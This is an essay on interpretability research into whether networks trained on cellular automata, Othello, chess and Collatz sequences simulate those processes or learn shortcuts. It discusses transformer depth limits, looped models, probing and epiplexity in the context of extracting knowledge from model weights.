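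The size of a network that has learned Life mostly reflects how hard it was to find the rule by training. A network with thousands of parameters may contain no more knowledge about Life than one with 29, so a microscope AI project could spend most of its effort on parts that were needed only for training.

### Repeating the rule

To predict n steps of Life, one can connect n copies of the 23-parameter network in sequence, or feed one copy's output back into it n times. For a thousand steps, the first arrangement has 23,000 parameters and the second still has 23. Both compute the same thing, and someone who understands one copy would learn nothing from reading the other 999.

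*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) measured how many layers a trained network needs for each step of a cellular automaton. The automata had rows of 20 cells, and each cell's next value depended on five cells, although "elementary" usually means three. Five binary cells can form 32 patterns, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Each of the 950,000 training examples had its own random rule and random starting row. The transformer saw ten successive rows and had to predict a later one. Burtsev estimated that about six and a half rows are enough on average to show all 32 patterns, and accuracy leveled off after eight.

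None of the rules in the test set appeared in training, so the weights of Burtsev's network, unlike those of the Life networks, cannot contain the rule it has to apply. They contain a general method for working out a rule from examples and applying it, and the particular rule must be somewhere in the activations. A model like this could help people discover the rules behind data from an unknown process. *AutomataGPT* (Berkovich, David and Buehler, 2025) pursues this idea more directly with a transformer that both forecasts two-dimensional automata and infers their rules.

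Burtsev's basic model had four layers. It predicted the next row with an average accuracy of 0.96 per cell, where coin flips would score 0.5. When it had to skip one row and predict the one after, accuracy fell to 0.80, and when it had to skip two or three rows, it fell below 0.75. The drop could have had several causes, so Burtsev changed the training in three ways:

| What the four-layer model learned to do | Skipping one row | Skipping two or three rows |
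|---|---|---|
| Predict one later row | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
| Predict the next four rows together | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Predict a later row and the rule | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
| Predict a later row when given the rule | nearly perfect | about 0.75 |

Giving the model the rule did not help it predict further ahead, so the lack of a rule was not the main obstacle. A lack of room for the intermediate rows was not the main obstacle either, because the model that predicted four rows together had a place for each. Burtsev therefore suspected that the number of layers was the limit, and trained models of different depths to predict four rows together. They needed about 2 layers to predict one step ahead, 4 for two steps, 7 for three and 10 for four.

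A network that applies the rule once every two or three layers would produce roughly this result. That rate also fits the results of the four-layer models, most of which could manage two steps but not three. The exception is the model trained to state the rule, which kept an accuracy of about 0.85 with the same four layers, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Burtsev also did not probe the layers for the intermediate rows, so the depth results are good evidence that each extra step requires extra layers, but weaker evidence about what those layers do.

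### Why depth limits the number of steps

A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, but each layer needs the results of the layer before it. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but not layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turns this into a theorem about circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates wired together without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no questions that circuits can answer with a depth that stays constant and a number of gates that grows only polynomially as the input gets longer. The gates may include threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) some number of their inputs are 1. The paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer only questions in TC⁰ in a single pass, if the precision of its internal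 numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel. Since predicting rule 110 is P-complete, a fixed-depth transformer could predict it exactly for inputs of every length only if P equals NC. The same is true of any other automaton whose prediction problem is P-complete.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that such results apply only to inputs that are long enough, so we can't use them to determine how many steps a 12-layer network can manage on a row of 64 cells. They also note that the results concern exact answers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* adds that even when a problem is inherently sequential in general, a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or solve them accurately enough to be useful.

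A network can also make up for missing depth with width, but the width it needs grows quickly with the number of steps. For an elementary automaton, a table that directly gives a cell's value after t steps has 2²ᵗ⁺¹ entries, or 32 for two steps, about 2 million for ten and about 2 trillion for twenty.

The depth limit applies to the sequential work a prediction requires, which may be much less than the number of steps predicted. Under rule 90, a cell's value after 1,024 steps is the exclusive-or of two starting cells. One attention layer could in principle fetch both, however far apart they are. A convolutional network whose filters cover only three cells would need 1,024 layers just to bring their values together.

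### Loops

One way around the limit is to apply the same layers repeatedly, as *looped transformers* do. *Looped Transformers* (2026) calls the repeated part the recurrent core and defines its effective depth as the number of its layers times the number of repetitions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that if a circuit of depth d can compute one pass, a circuit of depth r × d can compute r passes. If the number of passes can grow with the length of the input, so can the depth, and the network's number of layers no longer confines it to TC⁰.

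Not every repeated computation has this effect. Diffusion models generate images and videos by removing noise over many successive rounds, but *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proves that a diffusion model stays within TC⁰ if the network that performs each round is in TC⁰, even with infinitely many rounds.

In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) provide the clearest example of a looped network simulating an automaton that may well be irreducible. They gave looped transformers a row of 64 cells and applied the loop once for each step of rule 30. They trained the models on runs of 1 to 12 steps and checked only the final row. The plain looped model learned these well, but in longer runs its rows stopped being reliably correct somewhere between 18 and 31 steps.

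Kavuncu and Hafez then multiplied the activations carried over from the previous pass by 0.9 each time and changed nothing else. This added no parameters to the model's 49,472. After 60 steps, the new models got all 64 cells right in 99.56% of rows on average. After 1,000 steps, all five models still got more than half of their rows exactly right. This appears to work because small errors die out. If the network doesn't otherwise change an error, the original loop keeps it at full size, while the modified loop shrinks it to about 1% of that size within 44 passes.

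They also damaged the activations partway through a run, badly enough to change some of the cells. After that, a simulator can't recover the true row, but it can still apply rule 30 correctly to its own wrong row. The modified model went back to doing this in about 52% of damaged runs, compared with 8% for the plain model. This is strong evidence that the modified model had learned the update rule in a form that works on whatever row it holds.

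This model is close to the worst case for microscope AI. It predicts rule 30 far beyond its training range, but someone who took apart its 49,472 parameters would presumably find the eight-entry table for rule 30, along with the machinery needed to store and update a row. The factor of 0.9 is a useful discovery about how to build simulators, but not about rule 30.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, looked directly for the intermediate states. Their models read a shuffled list of links that join 16 numbered nodes in a ring, and had to say which node lies a given number of links from a starting node. One model ran the same block of four layers in eight successive passes. Probes showed the nodes on the route appearing in order, roughly one per pass. A model with four passes fitted several nodes into each, so one pass does not always correspond to one step of the process,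 as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also stresses.

Activation patching confirmed that the eight-pass model used these states. Sesodia and colleagues copied in activations from a run with a different starting node, then let the remaining passes finish. In two of three trained models, a patch after the second pass or later always led to the answer for the other starting node. In the third model, this happened from the sixth pass on. A model with 16 passes simulated a walk of 12 links forward, although going four links backward around the ring would have reached the same node.

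An ordinary 32-layer transformer, with eight times as many parameters, solved the same task only under gentler training. On a four-link question, in the first 25 layers, probes could not find any node after the start. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30. So networks that give the same answers can differ greatly in how easy their computation is to follow. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) also proves that a looped model can reproduce an unlooped one that has very few distinct layers while being only slightly larger.

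Even when a network runs in a loop, its states do not stay readable for long. In Sesodia and colleagues' model, probes could read a node for only about two passes after the walk had moved on. Kavuncu and Hafez trained models to recall earlier rows of rule 30, but none could recover old ones. Researchers who want the whole trajectory therefore have to record it as the network runs, and each recording applies to only one starting state.

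All this evidence comes from small networks on tasks where each step has a known correct answer. Sesodia and colleagues note that an earlier study of Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, found little sign of a step-by-step chain. They suggest that how the study read out the states may be part of the reason, and so may Huginn's training.

### Written steps

A model can also repeat the rule by writing down each state and reading it back. Language models do something similar when they write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude this case from their theorem because a model that reads its own output can go through its layers again for every symbol it writes. The model can therefore do more sequential computation as the text gets longer.

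In Burtsev's experiment, all four versions of the model were more accurate when they predicted one row at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, than when they predicted the same row directly. Writing out the intermediate rows takes more computation, though, and Finzi and colleagues found with rule 54 that this was worthwhile only when the model wrote 16 rows, counting the final one, and not when it wrote 2, 4 or 8. Errors can also spread from step to step, as they did in LifeGPT. Converting each cell to 0 or 1 at every step removes small inaccuracies, but the model then uses any wrong cell as if it were correct.

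Anyone can read written states without interpretability tools, but these states show only the trajectory. A person who read a thousand correctly written rows of rule 30 could work out the eight-entry table from the first few, and would learn little more from the rest that they could apply to a new starting row.

### When there is too little computation

Berkovich and Buehler describe two options for a model that predicts an irreducible automaton. It can approximate the behaviour, but its predictions will eventually diverge from the truth for at least some starting states. Or it can apply the exact rule repeatedly, but its size limits the number of steps. Loops and written steps relax this limit because the number of repetitions no longer depends on the number of layers. A model that has neither, and too few layers for the steps required, must approximate or fail.

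Microscope AI can reveal nothing about the later states if the network fails to predict them. A network that approximates them does better than chance without computing every step, though how it does so isn't always interesting. Burtsev's four-layer model still got nearly three quarters of cells right when it skipped two or three rows, and some of that accuracy may come from simple guesses. For instance, a random table of 32 outputs usually contains more of one value than the other, so always guessing the more common value gives a small advantage. The model might also compute two steps properly and estimate the rest. Any accuracy that explanations like these don't account for would have to come from regularities that take less computation to use than the rule itself, and a person might be able to use them too.

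## Telling a simulation from a shortcut

A correct prediction doesn't show how a network computed it. Suppose a person walks up and down a corridor of five squares. A network reads the list of "left" and "right" moves and has to name the person's final square. Walking into an end wall has no effect. The network could keep track of the person's square and update it after every move, which is a simulation. It could find the last time the person stood at either wall and count the moves in each direction since then, which is an exact shortcut. Or it could combine many rules of thumb, such as "after four lefts in a row, the person is at the left wall", that each cover a few situations and together give the correct answer for most lists.

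All three networks might give the same answers on ordinary lists, but their usefulness for microscope AI would differ greatly. Someone who reads the simulator learns only how the moves work. A person could learn the exact shortcut and use it. In principle, they could also learn the rules of thumb, but there may be thousands of them, and each may contain very little information.

### How a shallow network can skip steps

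The corridor is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its current state and the new symbol determine its next state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) asks how a transformer with only a few layers can follow such a machine through a long list of symbols. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the list. It also limits the network's width, because a wide enough network could memorize the answer to every possible list.

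Their simplest example is parity. A light is off at first, and the model reads a list of symbols where 1 means "flip the switch" and 0 means "leave it alone". A simulator that reads 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 goes through the states on, on, off, on, on, off. The shortcut is to count the 1s. There are four, an even number, so the light ends up off. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a single transformer layer can add up all the symbols at once and then check whether the total is even, however long the list is.

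In most automata the order does matter, but a more general method still works. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states. In the corridor, "left" sends squares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, and two lefts in a row send them to 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. A network can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 100 symbols, and the network never has to work out where the person was along the way.

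This method works for every finite automaton, but each combined function needs an entry for every state. The corridor has five states, while a row of 64 cells has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. The method is therefore no help with a cellular automaton unless the combined functions have a compact description. They have one under rule 90, but nobody knows of one for rule 30.

Some automata need even less depth. Krohn and Rhodes showed in 1965 that any finite automaton breaks down into simple components, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. Mathematicians call an automaton solvable if, roughly, it needs only counters that wrap around, like the light switch, and memory units that a symbol can reset. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can follow any solvable automaton with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the length of the list. This is impossible for an automaton that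 tracks how five objects have been shuffled, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Theorists doubt that the two are equal.

Training can produce such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using lists of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new lists, although training was unstable. In the corridor task, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) picked out the most recent contact with each wall, as the exact shortcut requires.

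### Four tests

**Does the computation grow with the horizon?** Researchers can train networks of different depths, as Burtsev did, and measure how many layers they need to predict further ahead. If the number of layers rises in proportion to the number of steps, the network is probably simulating. But it can also rise for other reasons, as it does when a convolutional network has to bring distant cells together under rule 90. Conversely, a very wide network may seem to have a shortcut when it only uses extra width in place of depth.

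**Do probes find the intermediate states in the right order?** Probes did in Sesodia and colleagues' looped model, but a probe may be reading the input or doing the calculation itself. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on numbers in base 8, to halve even numbers and to multiply odd numbers by 3 and add 1. A probe recovered the remainder on division by 16 perfectly from the trained network, but also from an untrained network with random weights and from the raw digits. Probe accuracy differed between the three only for features that depend on several digits. For the leading digit of the answer, probes scored 61% on the raw digits, 85% on the untrained network and 99.5% on the trained one. The order of the states can also mislead, because early states usually depend on the input in simpler ways than later ones. Probes might therefore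 find them in earlier layers even if the network never uses them.

**Does changing an intermediate state change the output as it would in the real process?** In the corridor example, one could edit the model's internal state halfway through the list of moves so that the person is on square 4 instead of square 2. The final answer should then match the result of applying the remaining moves from square 4, including any collisions with the wall. A drop in accuracy alone is not evidence of simulation, because damage to almost any important part of a network causes one. Copying a late layer's entire activity from another run also proves little, because that activity may already contain the other run's answer.

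**Is the network still accurate from unusual starting states?** The true update rule works from every state, while rules of thumb, or an approximation like LifeGPT's, may work only from common ones. But a network can pass this test without simulating, either because it uses an exact shortcut, which also works from every state, or because the test states weren't unusual in a way that makes its rules of thumb or approximation fail.

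A network's failures can reveal what it computes. Liu and colleagues trained their parity networks on lists in which about half the symbols were 1s. Accuracy fell when they changed that proportion, and it was worse for lists whose total number of 1s had been rare in training. That total should not affect a network that flips a switch at each 1. A network that counts the 1s first, and has learned which totals are even only for the totals it has seen, would fail in this way. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, remained perfectly accurate on the same lists.

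### Othello-GPT: an accurate board from many local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board. A new piece flips any unbroken line of enemy pieces between it and another piece of its own colour, so a move can change squares far away. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal next moves in random legal games. The games were written as lists of moves, without board positions.

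Probes could nevertheless recover the board from its activations. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Li's team got an error rate of 20.4% with linear probes, the simplest kind, and 1.7% with slightly more complex ones. The complex probes did not work on an untrained network, so they were probably not computing the board themselves. Nanda then found that linear probes work well if they are trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead of black from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) developed this result further. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven other language models trained on the game.

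After Li's team changed the board in Othello-GPT's activations, the network also predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. It could not have memorized the answers for those boards. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two variants of the game at once. They could edit the board in one variant almost as well with probes trained on the other variant as with probes trained on the same one.

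All this is good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but it doesn't show how the network computes the board. A person would update the board after each move, but a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed about earlier moves, so the network cannot update the board one move at a time through a whole game.

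OthelloGPT seems to rely on many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows one of them. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule ignores who owns B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

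Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, which helps to turn the board into legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central 16, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the same square legal. So the neurons seem to do what the trees describe, but other components usually contribute too, since the probability rarely fell that far.

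The account of the board itself is also incomplete. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that the attention layers roughly copy each piece's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the piece. Maar also wrote a set of rules for flipping pieces and disabled every neuron the rules did not call for. In most layers, the network then flipped pieces no more accurately than with all neurons disabled. Maar regards this as mild evidence against single neurons carrying out readable rules, but tested only one set of rules.

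Othello-GPT's weights contain far more than the rules of Othello, which fit in a paragraph, but much of this surplus seems to consist of separate versions of the same rule for different squares. For microscope AI, then, a surplus in the weights is not necessarily new knowledge.

### Leela: a chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that sees a single position and picks a move, and it plays very well even on its own. They wanted to know whether it has excellent rules of thumb or works out future moves internally.

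"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. For each one, the study made a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change should matter mainly to a network that calculates. The study then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its internal activity with activity from the changed position, one square and one layer at a time.

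The square where Leela would land a piece after the opponent's reply mattered surprisingly much. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The landing square of the immediate move and the changed square also mattered, as expected. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

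Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the later landing square back to the immediate one. It does so through a single one of the network's about 1.5 million attention values. Setting that value to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the later move with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves. It is less complete than the evidence from the Othello edits, because the patches made the right move less likely but didn't show that Leela would choose a different move to suit a different future. The puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of them, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.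 Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Later work supports this caution. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that Leela processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles where the network "forgets" the correct move, and argues that learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, someone could describe Leela's internal simulation correctly and still predict the wrong move.

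### The Collatz networks: reading the errors

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) worked out what their networks had learned by studying the networks' answers, especially the wrong ones, without using probes or patches.

Their version of the Collatz sequence replaces an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2 and an even number by n/2. The networks had to predict the result of a "long step", which applies the odd rule (an up-step) until the number is even, then halves it until it is odd again. In *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton gives the example of 11, which becomes 17, then 26, then 13, after two up-steps and one halving. In general, k up-steps and h halvings turn n into ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1)/2ʰ, so the result is easy to calculate if you know k and h. The obvious way to find them is to carry out the steps.

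Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers below a trillion. Final accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24. It rose in sudden jumps, and the levels were the same whatever the base. Each jump came when a network learned all the numbers with a particular *binary* ending, even if the network worked in base 11 and had never seen a binary digit. These were the first four:

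| Binary ending | Up-steps (k) | Halvings (h) | Share of odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% |

The base-11 network had learned the top two rows, which cover 37.5% of odd numbers, and its accuracy was 37%. It got fewer than 1% of the other numbers right.

When a number needed more halvings than a network had learned, the network usually did as many as it could. The base-27 network, for example, could handle one up-step followed by at most three halvings. The number 213 goes up to 320 and then halves six times to reach 5. Stopping after three halvings gives 40, which is too large by a factor of exactly 8. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were off by an exact power of two. Counting similar errors in k, wrong loop lengths accounted for over 90% of all failures.

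So the networks had learned the formula and a growing list of cases in which to apply it, but no general procedure for finding k and h. The base-24 network failed on every number with 11 or more up-steps, but only about one odd number in a thousand has that many, so a random test set would barely reveal the problem.

The pattern also led Charton and Narayanan to a theorem that the binary digits of n determine both k and h. k is the number of 1s at the end, but the rule for h is much less obvious. When k is 1, h is one less than the number of final digits that match the alternating pattern …010101. For example, 213 is 11010101 in binary. Its last seven digits match the pattern, so there are six halvings. Charton notes that the theorem is related to a result from 2006, so it may not be entirely new. It is still a good example of transferable insight, although it came from the networks' outputs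 and a human proof, not from examining the weights.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez followed up this work by training networks on a single Collatz step, which has no loops and so does not test the finding about loop lengths. Given enough data, the networks reached full accuracy in all six bases. They needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, but about 6,000 in base 8. In base 6, the carry that each digit passes on depends only on that digit, whereas in base 8 a carry can run through several digits. The base 8 network made more errors on odd numbers where a longer run was possible. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted which bases would be easier before training any of these networks.

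### Shortcuts that nobody has found yet

For most domains that seem irreducible, the only evidence of irreducibility is that people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. If a network has found one, the pessimistic argument about microscope AI fails at its first step, and the network's weights contain a shortcut worth extracting.

Researchers can look for a network that has found a shortcut even if they don't know what the shortcut is. If a network of fixed depth and modest width kept predicting rule 30 perfectly as the number of steps grew, it would have to be using less computation than simulating every step. Finzi and colleagues' language models showed no sign of this, but that is only weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because training can fail to find even a rule as simple as the Game of Life's.

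The Collatz networks may also contain an undiscovered method, though a more modest one. In an odd base, every digit of a number affects its binary ending. The standard way to find that ending is a weighted sum of all the digits, which is hard for transformers to learn. When Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks just to convert numbers from one base to another, only 8 reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases where one base is a multiple of the other. Yet their odd-base Collatz networks sort numbers almost perfectly by the binary endings they have learned. Charton and Narayanan could not explain how the networks do this, but the method must be in the weights.

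## How much structure training leaves in the weights

Researchers can estimate how much a network has learned without working out what it has learned. The closest thing to a formal theory of this is epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. They built it to compare training datasets, but it also bears on the third step of the pessimistic argument, that an accurate predictor's weights need to hold only the update rule and the machinery to apply it repeatedly. Under their definition, whether that claim is true depends on how much computation the predictor has.

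### Separating structure from noise

The definition starts from data compression. Suppose someone wants to send a long record to a receiver in as few bits as possible. They can first send a program that gives a probability to every possible record, and then send only what the receiver needs to pick out the actual one. An outcome with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to specify, so a cell that the program predicts with certainty takes no bits, and a cell to which it gives a 50% chance takes one bit. This is a two-part code, and its shortest total length is

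L(x) = min [ L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H) ]

where x is the data, H is a candidate model, L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write the model down, P(x | H) is the probability that the model gives the data, and the minimum is over all candidate models. A longer model is worth sending only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. They consider only programs that finish within T steps, and choose the program P* that minimizes

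|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

Here X is data from a random source, |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives the data, and E is the average over all the data the source might produce. The two parts of this best code are the two quantities they want:

- Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

Epiplexity is the length of the best program the observer can run with its available compute, and time-bounded entropy is the amount that remains unpredictable with that program. In a forecasting task, the program is also given the starting state, and both quantities then refer only to the final state.

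A million fair coin flips have about a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because nothing predicts them better than a very short program that gives heads a 50% chance on every flip. A million alternating 0s and 1s have almost no entropy or epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a small secret seed into a long string. The paper proves that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly as much entropy as coin flips and almost no epiplexity. Knowing the generator doesn't help such an observer predict the string without the seed.

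### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. An automaton has 64 cells, and most of its starting rows contain patterns that travel and collide. The data consists of 1,000 starting rows, each with the row that follows 64 steps later, so there are 64,000 cells to predict. Four programs are available:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to specify the data | Total | Operations per row |
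|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every cell a 50% chance | 50 | 64,000 | 64,050 | 64 |
| Catalogue of common patterns | 1,000 | 45,000 | 46,000 | 300 |
| Longer catalogue with collisions | 6,000 | 20,000 | 26,000 | 1,000 |
| Update rule and a loop | 300 | 0 | 300 | 4,096 |

An observer limited to 100 operations per row has to guess, so the epiplexity is 50 bits. With 500 operations, the first catalogue gives the shortest total, and epiplexity is 1,000 bits. With 2,000 operations, it is 6,000 bits. But an observer with 5,000 operations can run the rule for all 64 steps, so epiplexity drops to 300 bits. Entropy falls with each increase in operations.

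The amount of data matters too. With only 10 pairs of rows, guessing would take 690 bits in total and the longer catalogue would take 6,200. Neither catalogue would save enough bits to make up for its length, so observers would guess until they had enough compute to run the loop.

A predictor with more computation can contain less for people to read, so the middle compute budgets are the interesting ones for microscope AI. Someone who extracted the longer catalogue from a network could forecast rows with about a quarter of the work of simulating them, though less accurately. Extracting the last program would give them the rule, but they would still have to do all 4,096 operations for each row.

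### Measuring a trained network

Nobody can search through all programs for the shortest, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the candidate programs and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Counting the bits in the raw weights would give far too high a figure. For example, a billion-parameter network trained on three examples has learned very little, but its weights still fill a large file.

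One estimate of how much structure training leaves in the weights uses the loss, which is the number of bits the network needs at each point in training to specify the next piece of data. The estimate adds up how far the loss lies above its final value over the whole run, which gives the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its end. This area is small if the loss never falls, or falls at once and then stays flat, and large if the loss declines steadily for a long time. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Requential Coding* that this is only a heuristic, because it does not provide a procedure for compressing the model and recovering it.

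Qiu and colleagues' compression method trains a second network, the student, only on samples that the student itself generates. A teacher network, usually trained on the real data, selects which of these samples the student trains on next. Anyone with the same starting network and random seed can regenerate the samples, so a record of the choices is enough to rebuild the trained student. The number of bits per choice is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a standard measure of how much their predictions differ, so a choice takes almost no bits where they already agree. Qiu and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, larger ones compressed to smaller sizes, which fits the evidence from the Game of Life that extra parameters often help training without adding knowledge.

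Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to find in a network, but not whether anyone could understand it. The compressed network is a list of sample numbers, and a person would learn nothing from reading it. The method's computing budget covers both rebuilding the network by training and making predictions, so a rule that takes little computation to run can still exceed the budget if it takes too much to learn.

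### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues used this method in the experiment where language models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They ran each random row for 1,000 steps before using it as a starting row, so that the models saw the automaton's settled behaviour. For each of the three rules, they trained networks of many sizes, with one to nine layers.

Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and both measures were low, because each new cell is simply the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, so each cell equals the one that started 48 places to its left, counting around the end of the row. This shortcut replaces all 48 steps and can be applied by hand. Low epiplexity is therefore compatible with perfect insight, since a perfect insight can be short to describe.

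Rule 30 gave the highest possible entropy and no measurable epiplexity, because no network beat guessing within the budget. There is still something to learn about rule 30, whose table has eight entries, like those of the other two rules. When the same researchers asked for only four steps on 32 cells, the models learned to predict the result exactly.

They then made the four-step task harder by hiding up to five of the starting cells. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible starting rows, and a model that outputs the final row one cell at a time can use the first cells to rule out some of those rows. The models learned to do this about as well as possible. The training they needed grew exponentially with h, which would be consistent with running every candidate forward and eliminating those that disagree with the cells seen so far. Epiplexity also grew with h.

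The program that produced this data only ran rule 30 and deleted some cells, so the models had to learn a method of inference that the program did not contain. Scientists rarely observe the complete state of anything, so a model of a natural process would often need such a method, and its weights would then have to hold more than the update rule. It is less clear whether the extra part is worth reading, since it may be a method everybody already knows, such as trying every possibility.

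Rule 54 was the only one of the three with high epiplexity, although much of the final row stayed unpredictable.

### When the network can afford to simulate

Finzi and colleagues compared models that predict rule 54 directly with models that predict it step by step, which is a real counterpart to the invented example. The rows to predict were 64 steps ahead this time, so the 16 rows that the best step-by-step model wrote were four steps apart. The researchers call the step-by-step models "looped", although these models write out rows instead of repeating their layers as looped transformers do. The description lengths include the bits for the intermediate rows, which puts the step-by-step models at a disadvantage.

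As the direct model's budget grew, its predictions improved and its epiplexity rose. Once the budget was large enough for the 16-row model to have the shorter total description, measured epiplexity fell abruptly, because the 16-row model's own description was much shorter than the direct model's.

Their explanation is that the direct model had learned about travelling patterns and the 16-row model had learned the rule. They inferred this from losses and description lengths, and nobody examined either model's weights for a catalogue of patterns or a rule.

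Other explanations are possible. A cell's value after four steps of an elementary automaton depends on nine cells, so the 16-row model could have learned a single table with 2⁹ = 512 entries and never represented the eight-entry rule. That would still be a simulation with a fairly short description, but a reader would have to work backwards from it to find rule 54. The budget covers both training and prediction, so the sudden change might also have more to do with training, and could mark the point where training became long enough to find the rule.

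Rows prepared by running them for 1,000 steps contain mostly the patterns that survive, so testing a model on fresh random rows could help show what it learned. A model that learned the true rule should do equally well on them, while one that learned a catalogue of surviving patterns should do worse. Researchers could then use probes to check whether the direct model's activations mark the positions of individual patterns, which would be the most useful information for a person to read.

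The paper uses the same contrast to define emergence. It compares two observers, one with much more computing power than the other. A process is "epiplexity-emergent" if both need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the extra structure the weaker observer needs to predict many steps increases as the system grows. The Game of Life seems to fit, because larger boards have room for more kinds of patterns, but the paper does not prove this.

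### Why natural data may be different

Finzi and colleagues regard the rule 54 result as unusual because it requires a process with a short exact program and a model with enough computation to run it. In principle, a program that simulated the laws of physics might be a very short description of a photograph or a weather record. No observer could run that program in practice, so we should expect the best description an observer can run to get longer as the observer's computation increases, as it did for rule 54 before the drop.

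Chess is an intermediate case. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game, given an impossible amount of time. AlphaZero instead uses networks with tens of millions of parameters, and it learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces only from the rules and games against itself. Its weights contain this structure because the short program is too slow to run.

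The best reason to doubt that the pessimistic argument applies widely is that it assumes a model with enough computation to simulate its domain, and no such model is likely to exist for most natural domains. Measurements on natural data support the broader point only modestly. At equal compute budgets, English text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total in all three. These measurements show that networks extract some structure from natural data, but the prediction that they will never learn a short simulator rests on an argument about how much computation that would take, which nobody can test directly.

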